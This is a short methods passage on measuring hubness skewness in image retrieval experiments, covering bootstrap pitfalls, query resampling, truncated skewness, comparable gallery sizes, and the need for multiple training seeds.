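Skewness can depend almost entirely on one photograph. Suppose the appearance counts for 5,000 photographs have a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 10 and a skewness of 2. If one typical photograph gains 500 appearances, the skewness rises to 14.7.

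The usual way to measure uncertainty is the bootstrap, which recalculates a result on many random samples drawn from the data with replacement. In this example, resampling the photographs would give wildly different results, depending on how often the hub happened to be drawn:

| Times the hub is drawn | Share of samples | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 37% | 14.7 |
| 2 | 18% | 18.4 |
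| 3 or more | 8% | About 19.5 |

A better method is to keep the gallery fixed and resample the queries, which gives the hub's count of 510 a 95% interval of about 468 to 552. The team should resample each safe caption together with its unsafe counterpart and use the same samples for all models. To avoid exaggerating the highest count, the team can identify the most frequent image using half of the queries and count its appearances using the other half.

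Comparing ordinary skewness with a truncated version, which leaves out extreme counts, shows whether a change comes from a few items. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, adding the other losses to the first one reduced ordinary skewness by 40% but truncated skewness by only 20%. The truncated measure is useful only alongside the ordinary one because it would miss a single new hub.

Gallery size and k must be the same for every model. The safe and mixed galleries differ in size, so their skewness values are not comparable. Repeating the test with more safe photographs would show whether a hub remains a hub in a larger gallery or is replaced by new images closer to the target.

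Bootstrap intervals do not capture the randomness of training, and Yousaf and colleagues used a single seed, 42, for all their runs. Five seeds per model would be a reasonable minimum. If redirection made no difference, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that every redirected run had a higher maximum than every control run. With one run of each, the redirected model would have the higher maximum half the time. The five runs with a single target should also use five different targets, in case one lies near the centre of the queries.
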